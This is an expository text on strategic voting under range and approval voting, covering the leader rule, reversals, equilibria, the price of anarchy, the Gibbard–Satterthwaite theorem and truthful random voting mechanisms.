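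The rule follows from the formula for V(a) if every other candidate is far more likely to be in a near-tie with the leader than with anyone else. The weighted average is then almost equal to the leader's utility. The leader's most likely near-tie is with the challenger, so the voter decides whether to approve the leader by comparing those two. eigentaylor's *The Leader Rule in Approval Voting* reports that LeGrand found the same rule in 2002, and illustrates it with the 2000 US presidential election, treated as a national popular vote. A voter who preferred Gore to Nader and Nader to Bush would approve only Gore if Gore was leading, but both Gore and Nader if Bush was leading. Mixing up the leader and the challenger does little harm here, because the voter approves Gore and not Bush in either case.

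LeGrand describes another common rule of thumb, in which voters approve their preferred front-runner and everyone they like better. The table shows which candidates get the maximum score under each rule, first with the utilities above and then with candidate 4's utility lowered from 5 to 4.

| Rule | What the voter needs to know about the race | Utilities 3, 9, 1, 5, 0 | Utilities 3, 9, 1, 4, 0 |
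|---|---|---|---|
| Above the overall average | Nothing | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Moving average | The order of all the candidates | 2 and 4 | 2 |
| Leader rule | The leader and the challenger | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| Preferred front-runner and better | The two front-runners | 2 | 2 |

None of these rules requires much calculation. 11011110's *range voting harmful* (2024) considers this a fault, arguing that the strategic ballot is so obvious that strategic voting could become common and put truthful voters at a disadvantage. In a close race between A and B, a sincere ballot from voter 1 moves the gap by only 0.3 points, while a strategic ballot moves it by 1.

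The moving-average rule and the leader rule disagree because they assume different ways for a weak candidate to catch up. In *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, Smith (2005) gives an example with four new candidates, also called A, B, C and D, whose poll totals are in the proportions 100, 80, 70 and 10. The most likely way for C to tie for the lead is for A and C to meet at 85, which is still above B, so the voter should compare C with A alone, as in the leader rule. But if A and D met halfway, at 55, B and C would both be ahead of them. The most likely way for D to tie for the lead is for all four candidates to end up near 65, so the voter has to compare D with an average of the other three, using different weights instead of the equal weights in Smith's earlier rule.

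Laslier bases the leader rule on a different source of error. Each approval has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded, an assumption inspired by the disputed Florida count in 2000. The argument is convincing for the race between the leader and the challenger, but it fails for weaker candidates. Candidates can only lose votes in this model, so the third candidate can tie for first place only if both stronger candidates fall at least to its level. Suppose that 6, 5 and 4 voters approve the three candidates and that each approval has a 1% chance of getting lost. A three-way tie is then about 50 times as likely as a tie for first place between the leader and the third candidate alone. If we replicate the electorate many times, this ratio settles at about 24, but Laslier's proof works only if it approaches zero. When errors are this rare, the voter should compare the third candidate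 with something close to the average of the top two, much as in Smith's original rule.

The leader rule is better supported when it is derived from voters' beliefs about pairwise ties, as in the published version, Laslier's *The Leader Rule* (2009). It is a good rule if the most likely upset is a late surge by a single candidate, but such beliefs may not fit how people actually vote. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson games* (2019) studies elections with three candidates and a random number of voters, and finds that every stable equilibrium violates the usual assumptions about which ties are most likely.

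Smith's method has a related weakness because it uses a normal distribution to compare extremely unlikely events. Laslier shows that the normal approximation works well near the middle of the distribution but gives the wrong rates for these events. Smith acknowledges that the assumption may be unrealistic in the tails.

### Exaggerating without reversing

Voter 1's strategic ballot of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C hides a preference for A over C, but it contains no reversal, meaning that it does not score any candidate above one that voter 1 prefers. LeGrand calls a ballot without reversals "weakly sincere", and many papers on approval voting call it sincere. Endriss stresses in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that approval voting allows more than one sincere ballot in this sense. A voter can therefore choose strategically among these ballots without contradicting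 their own ranking.

With three candidates, a range voter never needs a reversal, which means scoring a less-liked candidate above a more-liked one. Raising the favourite's score to the maximum either makes the favourite win or leaves the result unchanged. Lowering the least-liked candidate's score to the minimum either makes that candidate lose or leaves the result unchanged. A voter considering a ballot with a reversal can therefore make both changes and keep the middle candidate's score the same. This removes the reversal, and the result is at least as good for the voter whatever the other voters do.

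In the three-voter example, voter 1 could score A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. The totals would be 1.6, 2 and 1.5, so B would still win. The reversal gains nothing here, and against other ballots it could help elect C. With three candidates, a ballot with a reversal can be among the best ones, but it can never be the only best one.

Smith's 2005 paper provides a harder test, with 19 voters:

- 8 voters prefer B to C and C to A.
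- 6 voters prefer C to A and A to B.
- 5 voters prefer A to B and B to C.

B wins under most rules that use rankings. The six voters who like C best prefer A to B, so they gain by falsely ranking A first. A then wins with 11 of the 19 first places. If everyone instead uses range voting and gives their first choice 1, their second 0.5 and their last 0, the totals are 8 for A, 10.5 for B and 10 for C, so B wins again. But if the six voters raise A's score to 1, A wins with 11 points, and they don't have to score anyone above C, their favourite.

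Supporters of range voting are right to value this property. Gibbard's work on truthful rules implies that, with three candidates, no deterministic rule based on rankings has it, apart from trivial ones such as dictatorship. But *Honesty Theorem* is too generous a name for the result in *Range voting "Encourages honesty"?*. Voter 1's ballot is consistent with the theorem, yet it conceals the score that made A the best candidate and reduces welfare by 0.3.

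### Reversals with four or more candidates

The proof does not extend to four candidates, because there are then two in the middle and the voter may have reason to score them in the wrong order. *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* gives an example it traces to Steven Brams. Two liberals, L1 and L2, are running against two conservatives, C1 and C2. The voter expects the two liberals to nearly tie with each other, and likewise the two conservatives, but does not know which side will be ahead. This could happen if rain will keep voters home in either the liberal or the conservative part of the country.

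Suppose the voter's utilities are 1 for L1, 0.9 for L2, 0.1 for C1 and 0 for C2. If the only plausible near-ties are between the two liberals or between the two conservatives, approving both liberals and neither conservative is pointless, because both candidates in each pair get the same score. The best ballot gives 1 to L1 and C1 and 0 to L2 and C2. It helps the candidate the voter prefers in each pair, but it scores C1 above L2, even though the voter likes L2 far more.

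The reversal stops helping the voter once near-ties between the two sides are even slightly plausible. Let P be the chance of a near-tie within each side, and Q the chance of one in each of the four pairs that cross sides. The strategic value of L2 is −0.1P + 1.7Q, and C1's is 0.1P − 1.7Q, so the reversal is the best choice only if Q is less than 1/17 of P. To know this, the voter would need detailed information about how the candidates' totals are correlated, which published polls do not provide.

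In Smith's four-candidate poll, with totals in the proportions 100, 80, 70 and 10, a reversal can be best even without correlations. The voter's utilities are 0 for A, 20 for B, 25 for D and a much higher value, say 100, for C. The voter gives the maximum to B, because the likeliest near-tie is between A and B, and to C, the favourite. D's score matters only if the polls were badly wrong about everyone. In that case the alternative to D is a gamble between A, B and C, with an average utility of 40 if the three are equally likely to win. This is better than D's 25, so the voter gives D the minimum despite preferring D to B. Under the leader rule, the voter would give D the maximum for being better than A.

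The web page also reports how often the moving-average rule led to a reversal in a simulation of voters with random, independent utilities. The share was zero with three candidates, about 3% with four, 7% with five and 30% with ten. These figures probably overstate the importance of reversals, since the rule's assumptions about ties are questionable and many of the reversals involve candidates with hardly any chance of winning. In Smith's simulations with four and five candidates, switching from a threshold ballot without reversals to the fully strategic one changed utility by only about one part in 1,000. Reversals also occur outside Smith's model. *Approval Voting* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) gives an example of an approval election with a stable equilibrium in which voters cast insincere ballots.

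Leaving random tie-breaks aside, a voter who knows all the other ballots never needs a reversal, however many candidates there are. The voter finds their favorite among the candidates they can get elected, gives the maximum score to that candidate and everyone they like better, and gives the minimum to the rest. Nobody they like better can win, and this ballot gives the chosen candidate the largest possible advantage over the rest. In the original example, voter 1 would give 0 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C.

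### When a middle score is the best one

The argument for extreme ballots assumes that every part of a point has the same chance of changing the result. This is reasonable in a large election, but in a small one the first half of a point may have a different effect from the second half. Smith's 2005 paper gives an example in which a voter's utilities for candidates A, B and C are 10, 5 and 0. The voter does not know whether the other voters' totals are (1, 1.1, 1) or (0, 1.1, 1.2).

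| Voter's ballot | Winner if the totals are (1, 1.1, 1) | Winner if the totals are (0, 1.1, 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | A | C |
| (1, 1, 0) | B | B |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | A | B |

If the two cases are equally likely, the extreme ballots in the table give an expected utility of 5, while the ballot with the middle score gives 7.5. B beats C in the second case if this voter gives B more than 0.1, and stays behind A in the first case if the voter gives B less than 0.9. The sincere score of 0.5 works, but so does any other score between those limits.

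In another of Smith's examples, a voter does best by giving the middle candidate a score between the minimum and the sincere score. One of the three voters has given 0 to A, 0.798 to B and 0.618 to C, and another will choose all three scores at random between 0 and 1. The third has utilities of 1 for A, 0.832 for B and 0 for C, and gives A the maximum and C the minimum. Smith simulated 25 million elections to estimate this voter's expected utility for different scores for B. It was 0.8359 for a score of 0, 0.8354 for a score of 1, and 0.8436 for a nearly sincere score of 0.83. The best score Smith found was about 0.58, with an expected utility of 0.8512.

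The gain is small even in this tiny electorate, and finding the best score requires a precise model of how the others will vote. A committee member who knows their colleagues well might occasionally have one. In a large public election, the top three candidates rarely finish within a point of each other. If the voter can ignore such three-way near-ties, and the chance of breaking a two-way tie is proportional to the gap between the scores the voter gives the two candidates, an extreme ballot is at least as good as any other.

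## Outcomes when all voters are strategic

Voter 1 got B elected because the other two voters voted sincerely. If everyone votes strategically, each voter's best ballot depends on the others' ballots, so we look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only their own ballot.

In the three-voter example, every candidate wins in some Nash equilibrium. If all three voters give C 1 and the others 0, C wins and no single voter can change that, because C would still have at least 2 points and no other candidate could have more than 1. The same holds for A and B.

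But voters 1 and 2 like C least, so giving C points can only hurt them. Suppose that voters always give their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0, that nobody picks a ballot at random, and that a lottery settles ties. B then has 2 points, C has 1, and each voter chooses only what score to give A. If A has more than 2 points in total, voter 1 can give A 0 instead, which leaves A with at most 2, so B wins or ties. If A has exactly 2, at least one of voters 1 and 2 has given A points and can make B the outright winner by giving A 0. B therefore wins in every such equilibrium. In one of them, voters 1 and 2 give A 0 and voter 3 gives A 1. Welfare is 2 instead of 2.3, the same loss as from voter 1's lie alone.

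### Equilibrium in a large election

Nash equilibrium rules out very little when there are many voters. As Laslier points out, any approval ballots that put one candidate three votes ahead of the rest form an equilibrium, because no single voter can change the winner. In 1993 Roger Myerson and Robert Weber proposed a narrower definition based on voters' beliefs about near-ties. *Preference intensity representation* (Núñez and Laslier, 2014) uses that definition to examine whether a finer rating scale changes the result when everyone is strategic.

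In this model all voters share the same estimates of P(a,b), the constant that measures how likely a near-tie between a and b is. Each voter casts a ballot that maximises the sum over pairs of candidates from Smith's analysis. The estimates also have to fit the ballots. If a has a higher expected total than b, then for any third candidate c,

P(b,c) ≤ ε × P(a,c)

Here ε is small and positive, so c is far more likely to be in a near-tie with the stronger candidate than with the weaker one. This is called the ordering condition. A set of ballots is a voting equilibrium if, for every positive ε, there are estimates that satisfy the condition and make every voter's ballot optimal.

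### Why range voting has the same equilibria as approval voting

Núñez and Laslier's result covers all additive rules, in which each ballot assigns points to the candidates and the highest total wins. They call a ballot extremal if it scores at least two candidates differently and is not a weighted average of other permitted ballots. With three candidates and whole-number scores from 0 to 10, range voting permits 1,331 ballots, but only the six that use both 0 and 10 and no other score are extremal.

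Their sufficient condition compares the extremal ballots of two rules after subtracting each ballot's lowest score from all its scores, which doesn't change the winner. If multiplying one rule's extremal ballots by some positive number then gives exactly the other's, the two rules are strategically equivalent in large elections. This means every equilibrium under one has a counterpart under the other, with the same estimates of near-ties and the same candidates in first place.

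The proof for range and approval voting starts from the fact that Smith's sum is linear in the scores. Voter 1's sincere ballot of 0.7 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C is a weighted average of two extremal ballots, (1, 1, 0) with weight 0.7 and (0, 1, 0) with weight 0.3. The sincere ballot's expected gain is the same weighted average of their expected gains, so it can be optimal only if both extremal ballots are equally good.

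Suppose many people share voter 1's utilities and all of them cast the sincere ballot in equilibrium. Let 70% of them switch to (1, 1, 0) and 30% to (0, 1, 0). None of them loses by switching, and A's expected total stays the same. The candidates keep their order, so the old estimates still satisfy the ordering condition, and everyone else's ballot is still optimal. We can repeat this for each group of voters until no middle scores remain.

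Some ballots are averages that include a blank ballot, which scores all the candidates equally. For example, (0.5, 0, 0) is halfway between (1, 0, 0) and the blank ballot (0, 0, 0). Such ballots never occur in equilibrium, because the voter would do better to replace the blank part, which gains them nothing, with a sincere ballot, which has a positive expected gain.

The extremal ballots on a scale from 0 to 10 are the extremal approval ballots multiplied by 10. Multiplying all the ballots by 10 changes neither the order of the totals nor which ballots are best, so every range voting equilibrium has an approval voting counterpart. Conversely, if we multiply the ballots in an approval equilibrium by 10, no range voter can do better with a middle score, because the gain from such a score is an average of the gains from extremal ballots.

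Dhillon and Mertens had already suspected that relative utilitarianism, used as a voting rule, would turn into approval voting in all but very small electorates. Núñez and Laslier's theorem also implies that cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to plurality voting. With two points and three candidates, for example, the ballot (1, 1, 0) is the average of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), so the only extremal ballots give both points to one candidate.

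The equivalence depends on how Myerson and Weber's model treats near-ties. Replacing many scores of 0.7 with a mixture of 0s and 1s leaves A's expected total unchanged, but it can make the actual total less predictable. This does not matter in the model, because the ordering condition depends only on expected totals. In a model that calculates the chance of each tie from the ballots, the switch could change those chances, so the proof would not apply directly. The theorem also does not determine which equilibrium voters will reach, so range and approval voting might elect different candidates if voters settle on different equilibria under the two rules.

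### Small electorates

The proof fails in a small electorate, where the expected gain may not be linear in the scores. Núñez and Laslier give an example with seven voters, candidates X, Y and Z, and scores of 0, 1 or 2.

| Voters | Utilities for X, Y, Z | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6, 1, 0 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 4 and 5 | 0, 6, 1 | (0, 2, 1) |
| 6 | 0, 1, 6 | (0, 0, 2) |
| 7 | 0, 3, 6 | (0, 0, 2), (0, 1, 2) or (0, 2, 2), each with probability 1/3 |

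X and Z have 6 points each, and Y has 4, 5 or 6. Voter 7 has an expected utility of 3 in each case, so voter 7 loses nothing by choosing at random. Choosing at random leaves voters 4 and 5 unsure how many points Y has. The next table shows what happens when voter 4 gives Y 2 points and varies Z's score, with voter 4's expected utility in brackets.

| Voter 4's score for Z | Y gets 0 or 1 from voter 7 | Y gets 2 from voter 7 | Average |
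|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins (0) | X and Y tie (3) | 1 |
| 1 | X and Z tie (0.5) | All three tie (2.33) | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins (1) | Z wins (1) | 1 |

The middle score is strictly best for voter 4, who wants Z to have a chance against X if Y is too weak but doesn't want Z to beat Y if Y is in contention. Núñez and Laslier show that this is also a perfect equilibrium, meaning it survives small chances of mistakes by the voters. It depends on a three-way near-tie and on voter 7 randomising in exactly the right way, so the example proves that equivalence can fail, but not that it often does. *Overstating*, an earlier working paper by the same two economists, reports that a larger choice of grades does not significantly change the set of possible winners in small electorates.

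### Which candidates strategic voters elect

For large electorates, we can use the equivalence to answer this question by studying approval voting. In Laslier's model, voters have strict preferences and follow the leader rule. Each voter compares the leader with the challenger, and every other candidate with the leader.

Suppose that these ballots form an equilibrium, with no tie for first or second place. The leader's share of approvals is then the share of voters who prefer the leader to the challenger. Every other candidate's share is the share of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. Every voter approves exactly one of the leader and the challenger, so the challenger, who trails the leader, has less than half. The remaining candidates have even less. The leader is therefore a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others.

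If there is a Condorcet winner, and one rival does better against that candidate than any other rival does, this also describes the only equilibrium without such ties. Laslier's derivation of the leader rule from lost approvals fails for weaker candidates, but the ordering condition leads to the same rule when there are no ties for first or second place. The result therefore holds in Myerson and Weber's model, and Núñez and Laslier's theorem extends it to range voting.

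Without a Condorcet winner, an equilibrium must involve a tie for first or second place. Smith's 19 voters have no Condorcet winner, because 13 prefer B to C, 14 prefer C to A, and 11 prefer A to B. If they all apply the leader rule to the latest poll, they cast the following approvals.

| Leader and challenger in the last poll | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| B, A | 11 | 8 | 6 |
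| A, B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| C, A | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| C, B | 5 | 13 | 6 |

Each row determines the leader and challenger for the next, and the last row leads back to the first, so the polls never settle. The winner depends on when the election takes place.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much strategic voting can reduce welfare. Each profile of utilities has a ratio, which is the welfare of the best candidate divided by the lowest welfare that any equilibrium produces. The price of anarchy is the highest such ratio over all profiles, so a value of 1 means that strategic voting does not reduce welfare.

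The price of anarchy, the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium, is infinite for range voting if we allow every Nash equilibrium. Suppose there are at least three voters and candidate X has utility 0 for all of them. If everyone gives X the maximum score and all the other candidates 0, no single voter can change the result. X wins with a welfare of 0, even if another candidate is everyone's favourite. *How Bad is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem under plurality voting and remarks that such an equilibrium can arise only if all the voters "simultaneously go mad".

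We can exclude it by ruling out dominated ballots. A ballot is dominated if some other ballot is never worse for the voter and sometimes better. In the examples below, every voter gives their favourite 1 and their least favourite 0, and no ballot is dominated.

Consider 100 voters with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 voters | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 voters | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 99 | 51 | 49 |

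With sincere ballots, A wins easily. But suppose that B's supporters give A 0 and C's supporters give A 1. B then wins with 51 points, while A and C have 49 each. B's supporters have their favourite, and C's supporters have already given A and C the maximum, so no voter can gain by changing their ballot, and no group can change theirs so that every member gains. A's welfare is 99 and B's is 51, so the ratio is 99/51, or about 1.94. Compared with A winning, B's supporters gain 0.01 each and C's supporters lose 0.99 each.

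A can also win in equilibrium. If everyone gives A 1, the totals are 100 for A, 51 for B and 49 for C, and no single voter can change the winner. This is a good result if A is worth 0.99 to everyone, but the same ballots are also an equilibrium if A is worth only 0.01. Each side then supports A for fear of the other side's candidate, and A wins with a total welfare of 1, although B would provide 51. The ratio of B's welfare to A's grows without limit as A's utility approaches 0, so the price of anarchy is unbounded even when dominated ballots are excluded. *Best Reply Dynamics for Scoring Rules* (Reyhani and Wilson, 2012) similarly argues that in voting games generally, too many equilibria remain after removing dominated ballots for them to be a credible prediction.

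The ordering condition excludes that equilibrium, because B's supporters should give A 0 when A leads and B is the challenger. But it still allows some bad results. Suppose that 49 voters value B at 1, A at 0.01 and C at 0, that 48 value C at 1, A at 0.01 and B at 0, and that the other three value A at 1, B at 0.01 and C at 0. A is the Condorcet winner, by 51 to 49 against B and by 52 to 48 against C. Under the leader rule, C's supporters also approve A to stop B, and A wins with 51 approvals against 49 for B and 48 for C. A's welfare is about 4 and B's is about 49. The ratio can be even worse in larger electorates, because A needs only a few supporters of its own to be the Condorcet winner.

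These equilibria require voters to be very confident about which ties are likely. In the last example, C's supporters value C at 1 but risk defeating C to help a candidate they value at 0.01. This makes sense only if a near-tie between A and B is more than 99 times as likely as one between A and C, even though B is only one approval ahead of C.

The 51–49 equilibrium has the same weakness. A and C get all their points from the same 49 voters, so they tie whenever they are ahead of B. If turnout is uncertain, C's side may be larger. In that case, a B supporter who gives A 1 instead of 0 turns an even chance of A or C into a win for A, a gain of 0.495 for that voter. If B is exactly one point ahead, the extra point instead turns a win for B into an even chance of A or B, a loss of 0.005. The voter should therefore support A unless the second case is at least 99 times as likely as the first,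 so even modest doubt about turnout is a reason to support the compromise candidate.

Models with random turnout leave more room for strength of preference to affect strategic ballots. *Analysis of Approval Voting in Poisson games* (2019) finds two classes of stable equilibrium with three candidates, and in both, voters regard one candidate as out of contention. The best ballots depend only on how voters rank the candidates in the first class, called direct equilibria, but also on how strong their preferences are in the second, called indirect equilibria. Strategic approval ballots can therefore carry some information about strength of preference, although much less than sincere range ballots do.

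### How voters reach an equilibrium

*On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) studies the price of anarchy of choosing the candidate with the highest reported welfare, assuming unit-sum utilities. It finds that the price of anarchy is unbounded in general but close to 1 for equilibria that arise from "natural dynamics". The results differ because the second excludes equilibria that voters would have no plausible way of reaching.

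The following process shows how the second result can be compatible with the 51–49 example. Voters start with sincere ballots and take turns changing them, but only if the change immediately elects someone they prefer. A starts with 99 points and B with 51. No single voter can close the 48-point gap, so nobody changes their ballot, and A wins with the best possible welfare. Unit-sum utilities give the same result, with starting totals of about 49.7 for A and 25.6 for B. The equilibrium that elects B still exists, but this process never reaches it from sincere ballots.

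More generally, a sincere range voter who prefers b to a already gives b the higher score, so changing the ballot can raise b's total relative to a's by less than one point. If the sincere winner leads everyone else by at least one point, no voter has a reason to change their ballot. If the lead is smaller, the first change replaces the winner with a candidate whose welfare is less than one point lower. A long series of changes might still lead to a much worse candidate, so this argument alone does not bound the final loss.

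The process also assumes that voters respond one at a time to exact totals. If a poll reports the sincere totals and everyone then applies the leader rule, B's supporters all lower A's score to 0 at once. C's supporters give A 1, and B wins by 51 to 49. The next poll shows B in the lead, and nobody changes their ballot again. Many people react to the same poll in a public election, so simultaneous changes are at least as natural an assumption there as taking turns. A price of anarchy close to 1 is therefore more reassuring for a committee that can revise its votes openly than for a national election.

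Some voting rules can still elect poor winners when voters take turns changing their ballots. Brânzei and colleagues defined the dynamic price of anarchy, which counts only equilibria that voters can reach from sincere ballots through a sequence of individual best responses. They measured a candidate's quality by its score on the sincere ballots, not by utility. Under plurality voting, the final winner's sincere score is at most one point below the best. The same is true under the veto rule, where each voter votes against one candidate, if there are three candidates. With four or more, the ratio of the best sincere score to the winner's can grow at least in proportion to the number of candidates. Under the Borda count with at least four candidates, this ratio can grow at least in proportion to the number of voters.

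The good result for plurality voting is partly due to an undemanding standard of quality. In the 51–49 election, B wins by 51 to 49 when everyone votes sincerely, and A gets no votes. No voter can gain by changing their ballot, so the dynamic price of anarchy on this profile is 1, even though B has only about half of A's welfare. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, by Kavner and Xia, later examined voters' utilities under the same kind of repeated plurality voting, which, according to the paper's subtitle, "Improves Social Welfare".

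*The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) excludes absurd equilibria by assuming that voters lie no more than they have to. In the model, each voter reports an ideal point in a space of possible outcomes, and the rule chooses the point with the lowest total distance from the reports. In general, the price of anarchy is infinite whether distance is summed along each dimension, squared, or measured in a straight line. When the possible outcomes form a box, with a separate range for each dimension, the price of anarchy is 1 for distances summed along each dimension and grows at most in proportion to the number of voters for squared distances, but it is still infinite for straight-line distances.

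Bailey and Tovey's assumption also changes the result of the 51–49 election if voters can use any score between 0 and 1. B can win only if B's supporters understate A's score, and they would then raise it until A tied with B. Even if ties go to B, any C supporter who gives A less than 1 could then elect A by raising that score. If all of C's supporters already give A 1, each could return to the honest 0.99 without changing the winner, so they are lying more than they have to. Therefore, no equilibrium that satisfies the assumption elects B, while sincere ballots satisfy it and elect A.

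## Why deterministic rules cannot be truthful, and what lotteries allow

Range voting sometimes rewards misreporting, so strategic voters can end up with a poor winner. A rule is truthful if an honest ballot is always best for the voter. When at least three candidates can win, the only truthful rule without chance is dictatorship. Lotteries allow many more truthful rules, including some that use the voters' scores.

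### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, worked with a very general object called a game form. Each player chooses a strategy, and the strategies together determine an outcome. A strategy can be a ranking, a list of scores or anything else. It is dominant for a player if no other strategy ever gives that player a better outcome, whatever the other players do. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, sets out the other definitions:

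- A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant strategy for every possible preference ordering of the outcomes.
- A player is a dictator if, for every outcome, they have a strategy that guarantees it.

Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Mark Satterthwaite proved independently of Gibbard, covers rules in which voters submit rankings. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) states it precisely. If a rule selects a single winner from rankings without using chance, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one voter always gets their first choice among the possible winners, or at most two candidates can ever win. This holds whether or not voters may rank candidates equally.

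Range voting with a fixed tie-breaking order is a game form in which each voter's strategy is a list of scores. With three or more voters it has no dictator. Gibbard's 1973 theorem therefore applies directly, so with three or more candidates some voter must lack a dominant ballot. Voter 1 in the three-voter example lacks one because the best score for A can be 0 or 1, depending on the other ballots.

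Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, give a shorter argument that using scores does not let a deterministic rule avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose a voter ranks the candidates without ties, and two ballots with that ranking but different scores elect different winners. The voter prefers one of these winners and will submit the ballot that elects that candidate, even if the other ballot is sincere. A truthful deterministic rule must therefore ignore the scores and use only the rankings, so the theorem applies to it. Under range voting, Voter 1 ranks B above A above C whether A gets 0.7 or 0.3, but A wins with 0.7 and B wins with 0.3. Range voting can find the best candidate only because it responds to such differences, but responding to them also makes it manipulable.

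### The idea of the proof

One proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem starts with two voters, rankings without ties, and a truthful rule under which at least three candidates can win. Candidates who can never win are left out. Voter 2's menu is the set of candidates that voter 2 could still get elected, given voter 1's ballot. Because the rule is truthful, voting honestly always gets voter 2 their favourite from this menu. Otherwise, they could do better by submitting the ballot that elects that candidate. The same is true of voter 1, given voter 2's ballot.

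1. Voter 1's favourite, x, is always on voter 2's menu. Some pair of ballots elects x. If voter 2 casts their ballot from that pair, voter 1 can get x elected, so x must win when voter 1 votes honestly. It follows that a candidate whom both voters like best always wins.
2. The menu depends only on voter 1's favourite. Suppose two ballots both rank x first, but only one of them leaves z on the menu. If voter 2 ranks z first and x second, z wins with one ballot and x with the other. A voter 1 whose honest ballot leads to z would submit the other ballot.
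3. The menu contains either x alone or every candidate. Suppose it contains y but not z. Let voter 1 rank x first and z above y, and let voter 2 rank z first and y second. Then y wins. If voter 1 falsely ranked z first, z would be both voters' reported favourite and would win, which voter 1 prefers.
4. The menu has the same form whatever voter 1's favourite is. Suppose it is x alone when voter 1 ranks x first, but contains everyone when voter 1 ranks y first. A voter 1 who likes y best and prefers x to z can then face a voter 2 who gets z elected. By falsely ranking x first, voter 1 would get x instead.

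Voter 1 is a dictator if the menu always contains only voter 1's favourite, and voter 2 is a dictator if it always contains every candidate. The result extends to more voters by induction.

Each step of the proof uses whatever ranking the argument needs, so the proof requires that voters may have any ranking. It fails when voters are choosing where to put a facility along a street and each voter likes a location less the further it lies from their ideal point in either direction. Choosing the median of the reported ideal points is then truthful, and nobody is a dictator.

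### What Arrow's theorem has to do with it

Even if scored ballots avoid Arrow's theorem because it concerns rankings, they can still be open to strategic voting. People sometimes argue otherwise because they confuse Arrow's theorem with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Arrow's is about combining individual preferences into a group ranking, as the LessWrong post *strategyproof mechanisms impossibilities* points out, while Gibbard–Satterthwaite is about choosing a winner. Arrow's conditions do not cover incentives, so a method can satisfy them all and still reward lying.

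Range voting satisfies Arrow's independence condition when scores are fixed, but voter 1 can still elect B by giving A a false score. Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to ballots of any form, including scores.

### Truthful lotteries over rankings

The theorems about deterministic rules do not cover rules that leave ties unresolved. Gibbard argued that it makes no sense to ask whether voters can manipulate such a rule until we know how it breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, the outcome is a lottery over candidates, and there is then no reason to use chance only to break ties.

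In Gibbard's 1977 model, voters rank the candidates without ties, and the rankings determine each candidate's probability of winning. A mechanism is truthful if ranking honestly is a best choice for every voter, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Random favourite is truthful. So is random majority, which draws two candidates at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter can affect that vote only by supporting one of the two, so it is best to support the one they prefer. Tossing a coin to decide which of these two mechanisms to use is also truthful.

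Gibbard proved that all truthful mechanisms of this type are similar to these examples. Each is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple mechanisms:

- In a unilateral mechanism, only one fixed voter's ballot can affect the result. Dictatorship is an example, but so is electing one of that voter's top two candidates with equal probability.
- In a duple mechanism, only two fixed candidates can ever win. An example is a majority vote between A and B that ignores everyone else on the ballot.

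Random favourite is a mixture of dictatorships, one for each voter, and random majority is a mixture of duple mechanisms, one for each pair of candidates.

The full theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition by also requiring two properties of each part of the mixture. First, moving a candidate up a ballot must never lower that candidate's probability of winning. Second, reordering a voter's top few candidates among themselves must not change those candidates' combined probability. Truthfulness requires the second property. Suppose a voter could raise the combined probability of their top two candidates by swapping them. A voter who valued both at nearly 1 and everyone else at nearly 0 would gain by doing so, and a mechanism that uses only rankings cannot distinguish this voter from others with the same ranking.

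It follows that swapping two neighbouring candidates on a ballot can only move probability from one to the other. Suppose voter 1 swaps A and B, and voter 2 swaps B and C. Voter 2's swap never affects A's probability, so voter 1's swap changes that probability by the same amount whether or not voter 2 has made theirs. Gibbard repeats this argument to show that the effect of swapping A and B is the sum of two amounts. The first depends only on the swapping voter's ballot, and the second only on how all the voters compare A with B. The first leads to the unilateral parts of the mixture, and the second to the duple parts.

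The theorem can fail if voters may rank candidates equally. In Gibbard's example, a dictator's favourite wins, and if the dictator has several favourites, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. No one can gain by lying, but the mechanism is not a mixture of unilateral and duple mechanisms. This exception helps little, because any truthful mechanism that allows ties must still behave like such a mixture whenever no voter reports a tie.

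### Point voting and supporting size

Salvador Barberà described the truthful lotteries over rankings that are both anonymous (they treat all voters alike) and neutral (they treat all candidates alike). As Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen summarise the result, every such lottery is a mixture of members of two families.

A point-voting scheme uses fixed probabilities a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₘ ≥ 0 that add up to 1. It draws a voter at random and elects the candidate in position k on that voter's ballot with probability aₖ. Voters do best by ranking honestly, because an honest ballot gives the larger probabilities to the candidates they prefer. Random favourite is the point-voting scheme with probabilities 1, 0, …, 0.

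A supporting-size scheme draws two candidates at random and counts how many of the n voters prefer each to the other. A candidate with s supporters wins with probability bₛ, where bₛ never falls as s rises and bₛ + bₙ₋ₛ = 1. The random majority scheme sets bₛ to 1 for a majority, 0 for a minority and 1/2 for a tie.

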